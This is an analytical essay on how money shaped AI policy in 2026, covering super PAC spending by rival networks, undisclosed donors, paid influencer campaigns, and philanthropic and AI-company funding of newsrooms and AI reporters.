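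Observers offered two explanations, and both may be right. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people hated data centres and AI they hadn't asked for. White pointed to an older tactic, in which a super PAC gives modest sums to near-certain winners to buy or reward loyalty and improve its win rate. White's account better fits one odd case, in which Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, who had co-sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act.

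Among competitive general election races, the network spent the most backing Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Stan put the spending on Graham at $4.8 million, and White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) put it at nearly $4.1 million.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its own network also had losses. It had spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, and he lost in November. In Colorado, it spent $600,000 against the Republican Gabe Evans, who lost his seat. Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, so the party's poor showing that night, rather than AI, explains much of this.

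### Which side spent more

Three weeks before the vote, Curi reported in Axios that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the elections. That week Hashim and Irwin put Leading the Future's spending at $28.4 million. If these figures are roughly right, the people who wanted stronger AI rules had outspent Leading the Future by about 1.7 to one, unlike in federal lobbying, where companies dominate.

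The comparison favours the safety side a little. Curi's total covers many groups and includes donations by individual researchers, whereas the smaller figure covers a single network and leaves out money that Meta put into its own super PACs. Axios said it had received the analysis exclusively but didn't name who had done the counting. Readers needed to know, because safety groups could use the number to look strong and their opponents could use it to argue that rich donors were buying the election.

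Curi's article was otherwise fairly balanced. It mentioned Coefficient Giving's close ties to AI executives, "especially at Anthropic". It also quoted Jacob Eliosoff, a donor who runs a cryptocurrency fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community. He said he started giving because he feared that Leading the Future would frighten politicians into silence. The article reported Democrats' criticism of Guardrails Alliance, a safety group that was backed by technology workers and had opposed some Democrats. Leading the Future replied that any AI law would need 60 votes in the Senate, so people serious about safety should be building a broad coalition.

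Hashim and Irwin were less even-handed. They wrote twice that Leading the Future had hoped to use "obscene amounts of money" to shape policy, but used no similar language about Public First Action's $80 million. They did report that Public First had just given another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and was running for Congress.

### Ads that don't mention AI

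Koltai looked at more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the networks' ads often didn't mention AI. Leading the Future funded an ad in Utah that praised the Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA", and one in Texas that called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs did much the same in Texas, supporting the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred with ads that took opposite views of President Trump.

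Leading the Future's silence about AI is easy to understand because its cause was unpopular, but Public First's is harder to explain. If voters were "firmly pro-safeguards", as Carson had said in a press release, an ad about safeguards should have helped his candidates. Perhaps voters told pollsters they supported safeguards but cared more about other issues.

Koltai treated the two sides about as equally as anyone covering AI money has, using the same records for both networks, naming the main known funders of each, and giving examples of each contradicting itself.

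Sledge's article also covered both sides but made them hard to tell apart. It opened by describing an "industry" that had hoped to be a kingmaker, and it counted Public First's spending as part of the industry's. In June, NPR's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* had similarly treated the contest as a fight within the industry. Anthropic's role partly supports this view, but Public First's disclosed donors also include academics, and the network spent its money on candidates who wanted to regulate the industry. Politico had also grouped the two sides together in 2023, when it treated Open Philanthropy's fellows as the AI industry's staff.

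Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) has the same problem. The watchdog group put donations from AI companies, executives and investors at over $180 million, and criticized OpenAI's and Anthropic's circles alike. It said the industry was spending to "drown out contrary and concerned voices". That description fits the attacks on Bores quite well, but it fits poorly with the $13.2 million that Public First spent to defend him.

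### Unnamed donors and unnamed suppliers

Leading the Future discloses its donors, but Public First's three super PACs do so only in part, because much of their money comes from Public First Action. That group had given them $24.3 million, according to Koltai.

Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* had criticised this secrecy earlier in the campaign, when the sum was at least $5.5 million. Anthropic's money could not go to elections, so the article argued that the $5.5 million must have come from other donors who had chosen to stay anonymous. Transformer found this ironic in a group that lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. Public First Action declined to discuss its donors. Michael Cohen, a Berkeley researcher who gave $500,000 openly, said the arrangement "seems pretty standard".

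Leading the Future has been less open about where its money goes. American Mission reported paying $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group, a newly created Delaware company, and Think Big paid $21.3 million to another, Lantern Production Consultants. The payments covered making ads, placing them and giving advice. In May, Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission that Leading the Future's use of these companies broke the rule requiring committees to disclose which consultants, pollsters and advertisers they pay. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the center, suggested to *The Intercept* that some suppliers might not want to be identified.

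Leading the Future has said that its tactics are legal. The commission doesn't have enough members to act on the complaint, so there may be no ruling soon. For a voter, a hidden donor is usually more serious than a hidden supplier, because the donor wants something from the candidate. But a supplier's name can matter too, for example if the same consultants also work for the candidate, because a super PAC isn't allowed to coordinate with the candidate it supports.

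A ban on election donations by federal contractors also affected companies on both sides. In late 2025 the Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* warned that Anthropic, which had a defence contract worth up to $200 million, might get round the ban by giving to Public First's nonprofit. The paper found a possible route but no payment, and the headline's "could" accurately reflected that. Anthropic later donated on the condition described above. Transformer reported that the search company Perplexity, also a contractor, gave $100,000 to Leading the Future through a technically separate entity called Perplex AI.

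### Who got called "dark money"

The phrase properly applies to Public First Action and to Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that Leading the Future helps fund, but not to Leading the Future itself, even if people dislike its donors. Public First Action passes money to super PACs, which spend it on elections, while Build American AI mostly tries to change public opinion.

Reporters and watchdogs used the phrase for both sides. The Examiner used it for Public First before the network was fully running, White's tracker uses it for Public First Action, and Transformer used it for both nonprofits in one article. That article was the most critical of Public First's secrecy, even though Transformer's publisher itself depends on philanthropy.

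Other outlets avoided the term. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) called Public First Action a "bipartisan 501(c)(4) nonprofit" and explained that it need not report its donors publicly, which tells readers more than the term would. By July 2026 the Washington Examiner had also dropped the term, and its *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) described the group as "nonpartisan". The group's legal form had not changed, though by then it had named its largest donor.

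### Two stories about paid influencers

In April 2026 *The Washington Post* reported that safety groups were funding YouTube and TikTok video creators. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* also ran the report, under the headline *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. In early May Taylor Lorenz reported in *Wired* that Build American AI was behind a campaign that paid influencers to promote American AI and warn about China's. The two reports concern almost the same conduct.

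The *Post* described an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley for about a dozen creators, who had to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society, including workplace automation as well as human extinction. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, was paying established YouTubers directly. The videos on its own channel had attracted just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, but one paid collaboration got 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of the popular programme SciShow got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

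Build American AI's campaign had two phases, according to International Business Times UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, which retold Lorenz's report. In the first, influencers praised American AI in posts about family routines or personal productivity. In the second, agencies asked them to warn that China's progress threatened American jobs, privacy and security. The agencies suggested scripts, some of which had creators discuss the race with China while cooking or looking after children. Sedova (2026), in the Russian magazine *Profile*, reported pay of up to $5,000 a video. Some creators refused because they disliked turning lifestyle posts into political messages.

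| | Safety groups (*The Washington Post*) | Build American AI (*Wired*, as others retold it) |
|---|---|---|
| Control over content | A 60% quota on a broad subject, plus advice | Suggested scripts and talking points |
| Money | $100,000 a month planned by one funder | Up to $5,000 a video |
| What viewers were told | Not addressed | Some posts carried ad labels, without making the funder clear |
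| Description of the effort | A "movement" and a "drive" | A "secret campaign" |
| Responses | Funders, creators and critics | Creators and an academic critic |

The harsher coverage of Build American AI has some basis. A script gives the payer more control than a quota does, and viewers have to guess at the motive behind an ad when its label doesn't identify the funder. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, published its application form and monthly budget, so it would be wrong to call its programme "secret".

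But the *Post* didn't ask the safety groups, or tell its readers, whether viewers had been able to see who paid for the videos it called "paid" or "sponsored". That was the central question in the *Wired* story. ControlAI and the institute may have had good answers. The article also didn't say who paid for the Berkeley fellowship, although it named Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn as donors to the wider movement and early investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving declined to comment, and Tallinn didn't respond.

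The sums are hard to compare too. The institute's monthly budget would buy 20 of Build American AI's videos at the top rate of $5,000 each, but that budget also covers other kinds of projects. Readers of the two stories could not tell which side was spending more on influencers.

The *Post* was probing in other respects. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety practices, said that some people in the movement were too cozy with AI companies. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that works on AI and civil rights, said the money on both sides had polarised the field. Drew Spartz, a YouTuber, described changing "blackmail" to "murder" in the title of a video about an Anthropic experiment. The video then reached 10 million views. Hank Green, who presents SciShow, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" to believe AI would kill everyone, which is evidence that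 ControlAI's money hadn't bought his opinion. The paper also disclosed its content partnership with OpenAI.

The article was weaker on the science. It said that most AI experts saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity, but cited no survey. It opened by describing an artificial lawn and a former Anthropic engineer in a muscle top who reached the stage on inline skates. The details were presumably accurate, but they make people look eccentric before readers have heard their argument. The agencies hiring influencers for Build American AI held no comparable event for a reporter to describe.

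### Following the links

In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* looked further into industry's side and identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote articles about AI. Most of the articles favoured the industry or the Trump administration's AI policy. The writer, Philip Dowdell, noticed that the influencers' shortened links passed through a tracking address that seemed to belong to Urban Legend, a marketing company, before reaching the article. He found at least two dozen such campaigns on AI. Most of the posts gave no sign that anyone had paid for them. Among the posts labelled as ads, one named Build American AI.

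The links are good evidence of who ran the campaigns but not of who paid for them. Dowdell was careful to write "likely", and he reported that three of the promoted articles took a cautious or pro-safety line. The headline's question remains mostly unanswered, because Urban Legend declined to comment and a campaign that helped Nvidia could have had a different client. The site's owner, The Midas Project, also takes a side in this debate, as it campaigns for more accountability from AI companies. The comparison would be much fairer if someone also searched the links and sponsorship labels of creators who work with safety groups.

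Interested parties adapted *Wired*'s story to their own purposes, as they had Politico's in 2023. People's Daily Online used it in *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) to argue that America was hyping a Chinese threat. As part of China's state media, the site had as clear an interest in that conclusion as Build American AI had in the opposite one.

Election reporters usually covered both networks in one article, because federal filings list both and a table of spending looks incomplete with only one. No such register exists for payments to influencers, and reporters mostly wrote about one side at a time. A Semafor article was an exception. According to Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback*, it covered claims that China was stirring up opposition to American data centres and also cited Lorenz's findings about Build American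 AI.

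## Who pays for the journalism

News organisations also take money from people with a stake in AI policy. Philanthropists who fear catastrophic risk pay the salaries of some AI reporters, while AI companies give newsrooms grants to adopt AI tools and pay publishers to use their articles. Few readers knew about the salaries until OpenAI objected to one of them in autumn 2025.

### OpenAI's complaint to NBC

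In October 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, as part of its dispute with Elon Musk. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, said in an interview quoted by Futurism that OpenAI wanted to know about every former employee and congressional office his group had spoken to. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, played the subpoenas down as routine fact-finding.

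The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism placed a reporter at NBC on a fellowship. The reporter wrote a story that mentioned the Future of Life Institute, one of Tarbell's donors. OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, and NBC then quietly added a disclosure, as Tani (2025) reported in the Semafor article *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*.

OpenAI was right that readers needed the disclosure, the kind of context Nirit Weiss-Blatt has long demanded. But the complaint didn't show that anything in the story was wrong. Kwon defended the subpoenas as routine and did not deny that OpenAI had sent them.

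The Washington Examiner published its article on the fellowship at about the time Semafor began asking questions. Tani mentioned the timing but offered no evidence that OpenAI had prompted the article, and the company declined to comment. Semafor's report followed on 7 December.

### How a fellow gets into a newsroom

Fellows train full-time over the summer, then work for nine months as reporters in a host newsroom, according to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page. Tarbell pays them between $75,000 and $135,000, depending on experience and city. Applicants take a work test and an interview with Tarbell before they meet any newsroom, so Tarbell decides whom the editors can choose from.

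The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. Hosts have included Bloomberg, *TIME*, *The Guardian*, *The Verge* and the *Los Angeles Times*. By 2026, Tarbell also listed NPR, CNBC, *Fortune* and *USA Today* as partners. Semafor also had a fellow but ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, told Semafor that the center "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and *The Verge*'s parent company told Semafor that fellows answer to the newsroom's editors. Neither Semafor nor the Examiner found a case in which Tarbell or a donor had asked for a story or changed one.

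As with the Horizon fellows in Congress, a promise not to interfere with the journalists' work doesn't rule out bias in choosing them. Tarbell says it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", according to the Washington Examiner. That is a better rule than Open Philanthropy's in 2021, which asked prospective policy fellows to share its priorities.

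But Tarbell does have its own view of AI. In a 2025 fundraising appeal, the Tarbell Center said newsrooms would fail to cover transformative AI and its risks urgently enough, partly because journalists were sceptical about both. It hoped every major newsroom would have a team with a deep understanding of those risks. It also said investigations could expose industry's influence on regulation, and gave SB 1047 and Leading the Future as examples, but it gave no example from the philanthropists' side.

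### Tarbell's donors

*Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in Manifund's database of AI safety grants, shows that Tarbell had received almost $26.0 million by autumn 2026. Coefficient Giving gave 89% of it and Jaan Tallinn 8%. The Future of Life Institute gave $150,000, less than 1%. OpenAI had complained about one of Tarbell's smaller donors, although the institute was the donor that appeared in the story.

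In August 2026, Fox News reported that Coefficient's gifts totaled more than $4.7 million. A couple of months later, Manifund's database listed $23.1 million. A large recent grant, or a delay in publishing one, might explain the difference.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, recommended a $10,000 grant to Tarbell after several of its journalists had interviewed him. He said they had read the research, asked critical questions and made fewer factual errors than most reporters he dealt with. He may well be right, and the grant was small, but it meant that one of the reporters' sources was helping to fund their programme. In September 2026, Tarbell returned all the money it had raised on Manifund's donation site, including this grant, because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, a former colleague of Sam Bankman-Fried.

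Some newsrooms avoid this problem by refusing certain donors. Floodlight, which covers climate change, accepts money for particular topics but not from donors who pose a conflict of interest. Under that rule, Tarbell could have refused the Future of Life Institute's money with little effect. But it could not exist in its present form without money from Coefficient, which funds many of the groups that AI reporters write about.

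Tarbell therefore depends on its firewall and on disclosure. It names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks partner newsrooms to disclose its support, but they don't always do so. In *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters*, Briceno (2026) reported for Fox News that *TIME* and *The Verge* were among those that did not. The complaint is fair regardless of Fox's politics, and newsrooms could resolve it by adding a one-sentence disclosure to the end of each article.

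### Does the money change the stories?

The Examiner reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. It said many of the angles were popular with effective altruists who worry about AI. Its examples included chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models and data centres' energy use. But most of these are present harms that Deborah Raji and others accused effective altruists of neglecting. The Examiner also didn't compare the fellows with other technology reporters at the same outlets, who may have written about similar subjects.

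The paper made a stronger point about layoffs. NBC announced large cuts in October 2025, a month after taking on a fellow whose salary it didn't have to pay. A donor can affect which subjects still have a reporter, even without influencing what the newsroom writes about them.

Academic research on other nonprofit news suggests the same. Martin Scott, Mel Bunce and Kate Wright interviewed journalists and funders for *Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism* (2019), a study of international news. They found that foundations didn't try to dictate content, but their money steered journalists towards longer reports on a few themes the foundations cared about. If Tarbell works similarly, its donors get more reporting on AI, and a higher share of it comes from people who take catastrophic risk seriously, even if no one breaches the firewall.

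Tani thought the fellows had done interesting work, including real scoops, and that some of it was positive about AI or critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. But he wrote that with trust in the media at a record low, editors should think twice about taking reporters paid by a group with an ideological view of the story. Because his argument is about trust, it holds even if every fellow is scrupulously fair. It also applies to a reporter on a company's payroll, whom most editors would presumably reject outright.

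He asked an expert on nonprofit media ethics for an opinion, but the expert had ties to one of the organisations involved and declined.

Other critics were much less careful. The Dossier's newsletter article *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* called Tarbell part of a "Billionaire-Backed AI Fear Factory". In September 2026 the Examiner returned to the subject with Crozier (2026), *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. The quotation marks around "independent" imply that the groups do what their donors want, a much stronger claim than that donors fund them.

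### Transformer

Tarbell also publishes Transformer, a newsletter about AI policy that has broken some of the most useful stories about a16z and Leading the Future. *The New York Times*, Politico and the *Financial Times* have cited it, according to Tarbell. Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* page says the publication covers AI from the view that transformative AI may be near and may pose risks to the whole of society. Transformer forbids staff to own shares in individual companies they cover. It also promises to disclose the funding relationship whenever it reports on a funder or interviews someone who works for one.

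That promise doesn't require a disclosure in an article about Leading the Future, because the article isn't about Transformer's funder, even though Coefficient supports groups on the other side. Reporters who repeat Transformer's findings should mention its funding for the same reason. Transformer's record is better than its critics might expect, since it was harder than most outlets on Public First's unnamed donors. But it also takes positions. On 9 November 2026 it published an editor's call for Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign. Huang resigned three days later, and the board reappointed him on 23 November.

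### New grants in 2026

In October 2026 Tarbell promised to spend $10 million by the end of 2027 on grants to newsrooms and other AI reporting projects, according to *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026). Its earlier grants ranged from $1,000 to $20,000. Most of the new ones will be between $50,000 and $500,000, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), which summarizes Semafor's report.

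The first grant, worth $480,000, went to *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton. Roose told Semafor that Newton had worked with Tarbell before and that Tarbell had not interfered in editorial decisions. Newton had also helped judge Tarbell's smaller reporting grants, according to a call for applications posted on Creative Writing News. Nothing suggests that he had a say in the podcast's grant, but reporters would likely question a think tank that gave its biggest award to one of its own judges.

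NPR received another $250,000 for its "Power and Influence" desk to cover how AI is connected to politics and money. Tarbell's priorities for the fund include how AI companies and allied political groups influence American politics. Philanthropists are therefore paying for investigations of their opponents' spending. An NPR investigation of Coefficient Giving would be the best test of the firewall.

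A dispute at *The New York Times* in November involved a donor with a financial stake in Anthropic. The blog ZeroHedge reported that Jasmine Sun, a newly hired opinion writer, had received $50,000 earlier in the year as a reporter in residence at the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's founder. The Chinese news site Phoenix retold the story in *纽约时报AI专栏作者被曝接受Anthropic投资方资助* (2026). Omidyar had bought $1.5 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt exchange FTX in 2024, and they were worth more than $55 million when trading opened. The day before, the *Times* had published Sun's essay on what Anthropic's employees believe, without mentioning the residency.

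Omidyar said its residents have complete editorial autonomy. Crosson said that Tarbell, which had also supported Sun, had paid for a different article, on data centres, which disclosed the grant. Phoenix noted that there was no direct evidence of interference. The omission was still worse than NBC's, because the Future of Life Institute had a cause and a dispute with OpenAI, while Omidyar owned a large stake in the company Sun was writing about, on the day that company set its share price.

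The Associated Press, Tech Policy Press and Proof News are among the other newsrooms that have taken Omidyar's money. All three could reasonably mention the same shares when they tell readers about their funding.

### Grants from AI companies

OpenAI has given newsrooms more than Tarbell has received from all its donors, though much of it was credits for using AI tools. In 2023 it gave the American Journalism Project, which supports local nonprofit newsrooms, $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits. It renewed the deal in July 2026 with $5 million in cash and $3 million in credits, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026).

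OpenAI and Microsoft also put $10 million into a fellowship programme at the Lenfest Institute, which supports local journalism, as Axios reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024). In September 2026, OpenAI alone added $10 million, half of it in credits, according to Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (2026).

| | Tarbell | Lenfest and American Journalism Project |
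|---|---|---|
| Main payer | Coefficient Giving | OpenAI, with Microsoft in 2024 |
| Amount | $26.0 million received since 2022, for all its work | About $38 million pledged since 2023, at least $13 million of it in credits |
| What newsrooms get | Reporters and reporting grants | Engineers, cash and AI tools |
| Typical work | Articles about AI | Translation, data analysis, fundraising, advertising sales |
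| What the payer might gain | More attention to AI's risks | Customers and goodwill |

Tom Rubin, who runs OpenAI's work with publishers, told Axios that the partnerships served the company's mission and were not commercial imperatives. The credits make that hard to fully accept, because a newsroom that builds its systems around ChatGPT may well keep paying for it after they run out.

Some of the work has little to do with what appears in the paper. Nieman Lab (2024) reported, for example, that *The Seattle Times* planned to use AI to help its advertising staff. Ben Werdmuller, who took part in the Lenfest programme as a technology director at the investigative newsroom ProPublica, wrote in *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding* (2026) that he felt no pressure to give up his "extremely careful approach" to AI. His experience is reassuring about the use of AI tools, but he wasn't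 an editor deciding whether to investigate OpenAI.

The headlines about these grants have been friendly. Axios called OpenAI's money a "bet on local news", while Fox asked who was "bankrolling" Tarbell's reporters. Part of the difference is that Axios mostly covers business deals, whereas Fox was writing an exposé. Axios disclosed that OpenAI was helping to pay for Axios's expansion into several cities. The Pulitzer Center, which funds reporting on AI's present harms, was unusual in attacking both sides at once. Its announcement *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* accused Big Tech of "capturing media through grantmaking" and of pushing "extinction narratives".

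### Licences, lawsuits and owners

Licensing deals can be worth far more than grants. In 2024 News Corp agreed to let OpenAI use its articles, in a deal that the *Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns, valued at more than $250 million over five years. That is almost ten times everything Tarbell had received by autumn 2026. News Corp also owns the *New York Post*, where Lydia Moynihan's column relied on Build American AI. The Murdoch family controls both News Corp and Fox, so Fox's question about who pays for AI reporting also applies to News Corp.

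Politico's owner, the German publisher Axel Springer, announced its own deal with OpenAI in December 2023, ten days after Brendan Bordelon named OpenAI as a funder of fellows in the Senate. The deal allowed ChatGPT to summarise articles from Politico and other titles, and OpenAI to train its models on them. It is a poor explanation for Bordelon's harsher October article on Open Philanthropy, even if talks had already begun, because he treated OpenAI with suspicion in that article too.

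Other publishers have an interest in making OpenAI look bad. *The New York Times* sued the company in 2023, and in July 2026 the paper and 16 other media organisations accused it of withholding evidence, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. OpenAI accuses the *Times* of "aggressive and unreasonable litigation tactics" in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. The *Times* has also licensed its articles to Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic.

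Some owners of news outlets have financial interests in AI. Jeff Bezos, who bought *The Washington Post* in 2013, founded Amazon. Marc Benioff, who bought *TIME* in 2018, co-founded Salesforce, whose venture arm joined a funding round for Anthropic in May 2023. A month later, *TIME* exposed lobbying in Brussels by OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. The timing doesn't prove that the investment influenced the story, and *TIME*'s documents were real. But a critic who distrusts a story about OpenAI because Tarbell paid the reporter's salary would have to distrust *TIME*'s story for the same reason.

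In February 2025 Bezos, the *Post*'s owner, announced that its opinion pages would defend "personal liberties and free markets", and the opinion editor left. His order didn't cover the paper's news reporting. No one has shown that a Tarbell donor intervened as directly.

### A reporter or a software grant?

Funding an AI reporter's salary is more likely to affect coverage than funding AI tools, at least per dollar. The reporter publishes stories about AI for nine months, while an engineer on a Lenfest grant may spend the same time working on a translation tool. Funding a reporter probably affects how much a newsroom writes about AI, and which parts of it, more than whether a given article is fair.

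Company money is more likely to affect coverage through the stories that editors decide not to pursue. A small newsroom that relies on OpenAI's cash and software might hesitate to investigate the company, and nobody outside would know. The larger outlets don't seem to have hesitated. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* has taken part in the Lenfest programme but still printed the accusation that OpenAI had withheld evidence. Axios reported on the revolt inside OpenAI over its president's political donations. *Wired*'s owner, Condé Nast, also has a licensing deal with OpenAI, yet the magazine exposed Build American AI's influencer campaign. These outlets have other income and large staffs, so they are weak evidence of how a local nonprofit with six reporters would act.

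Researchers could measure both effects by counting a newsroom's AI stories, and the companies and funders those stories criticise, before and after it joins either programme. They could then compare the results with those from similar newsrooms that joined neither. *The Seattle Times* would be a difficult case because it has joined both.
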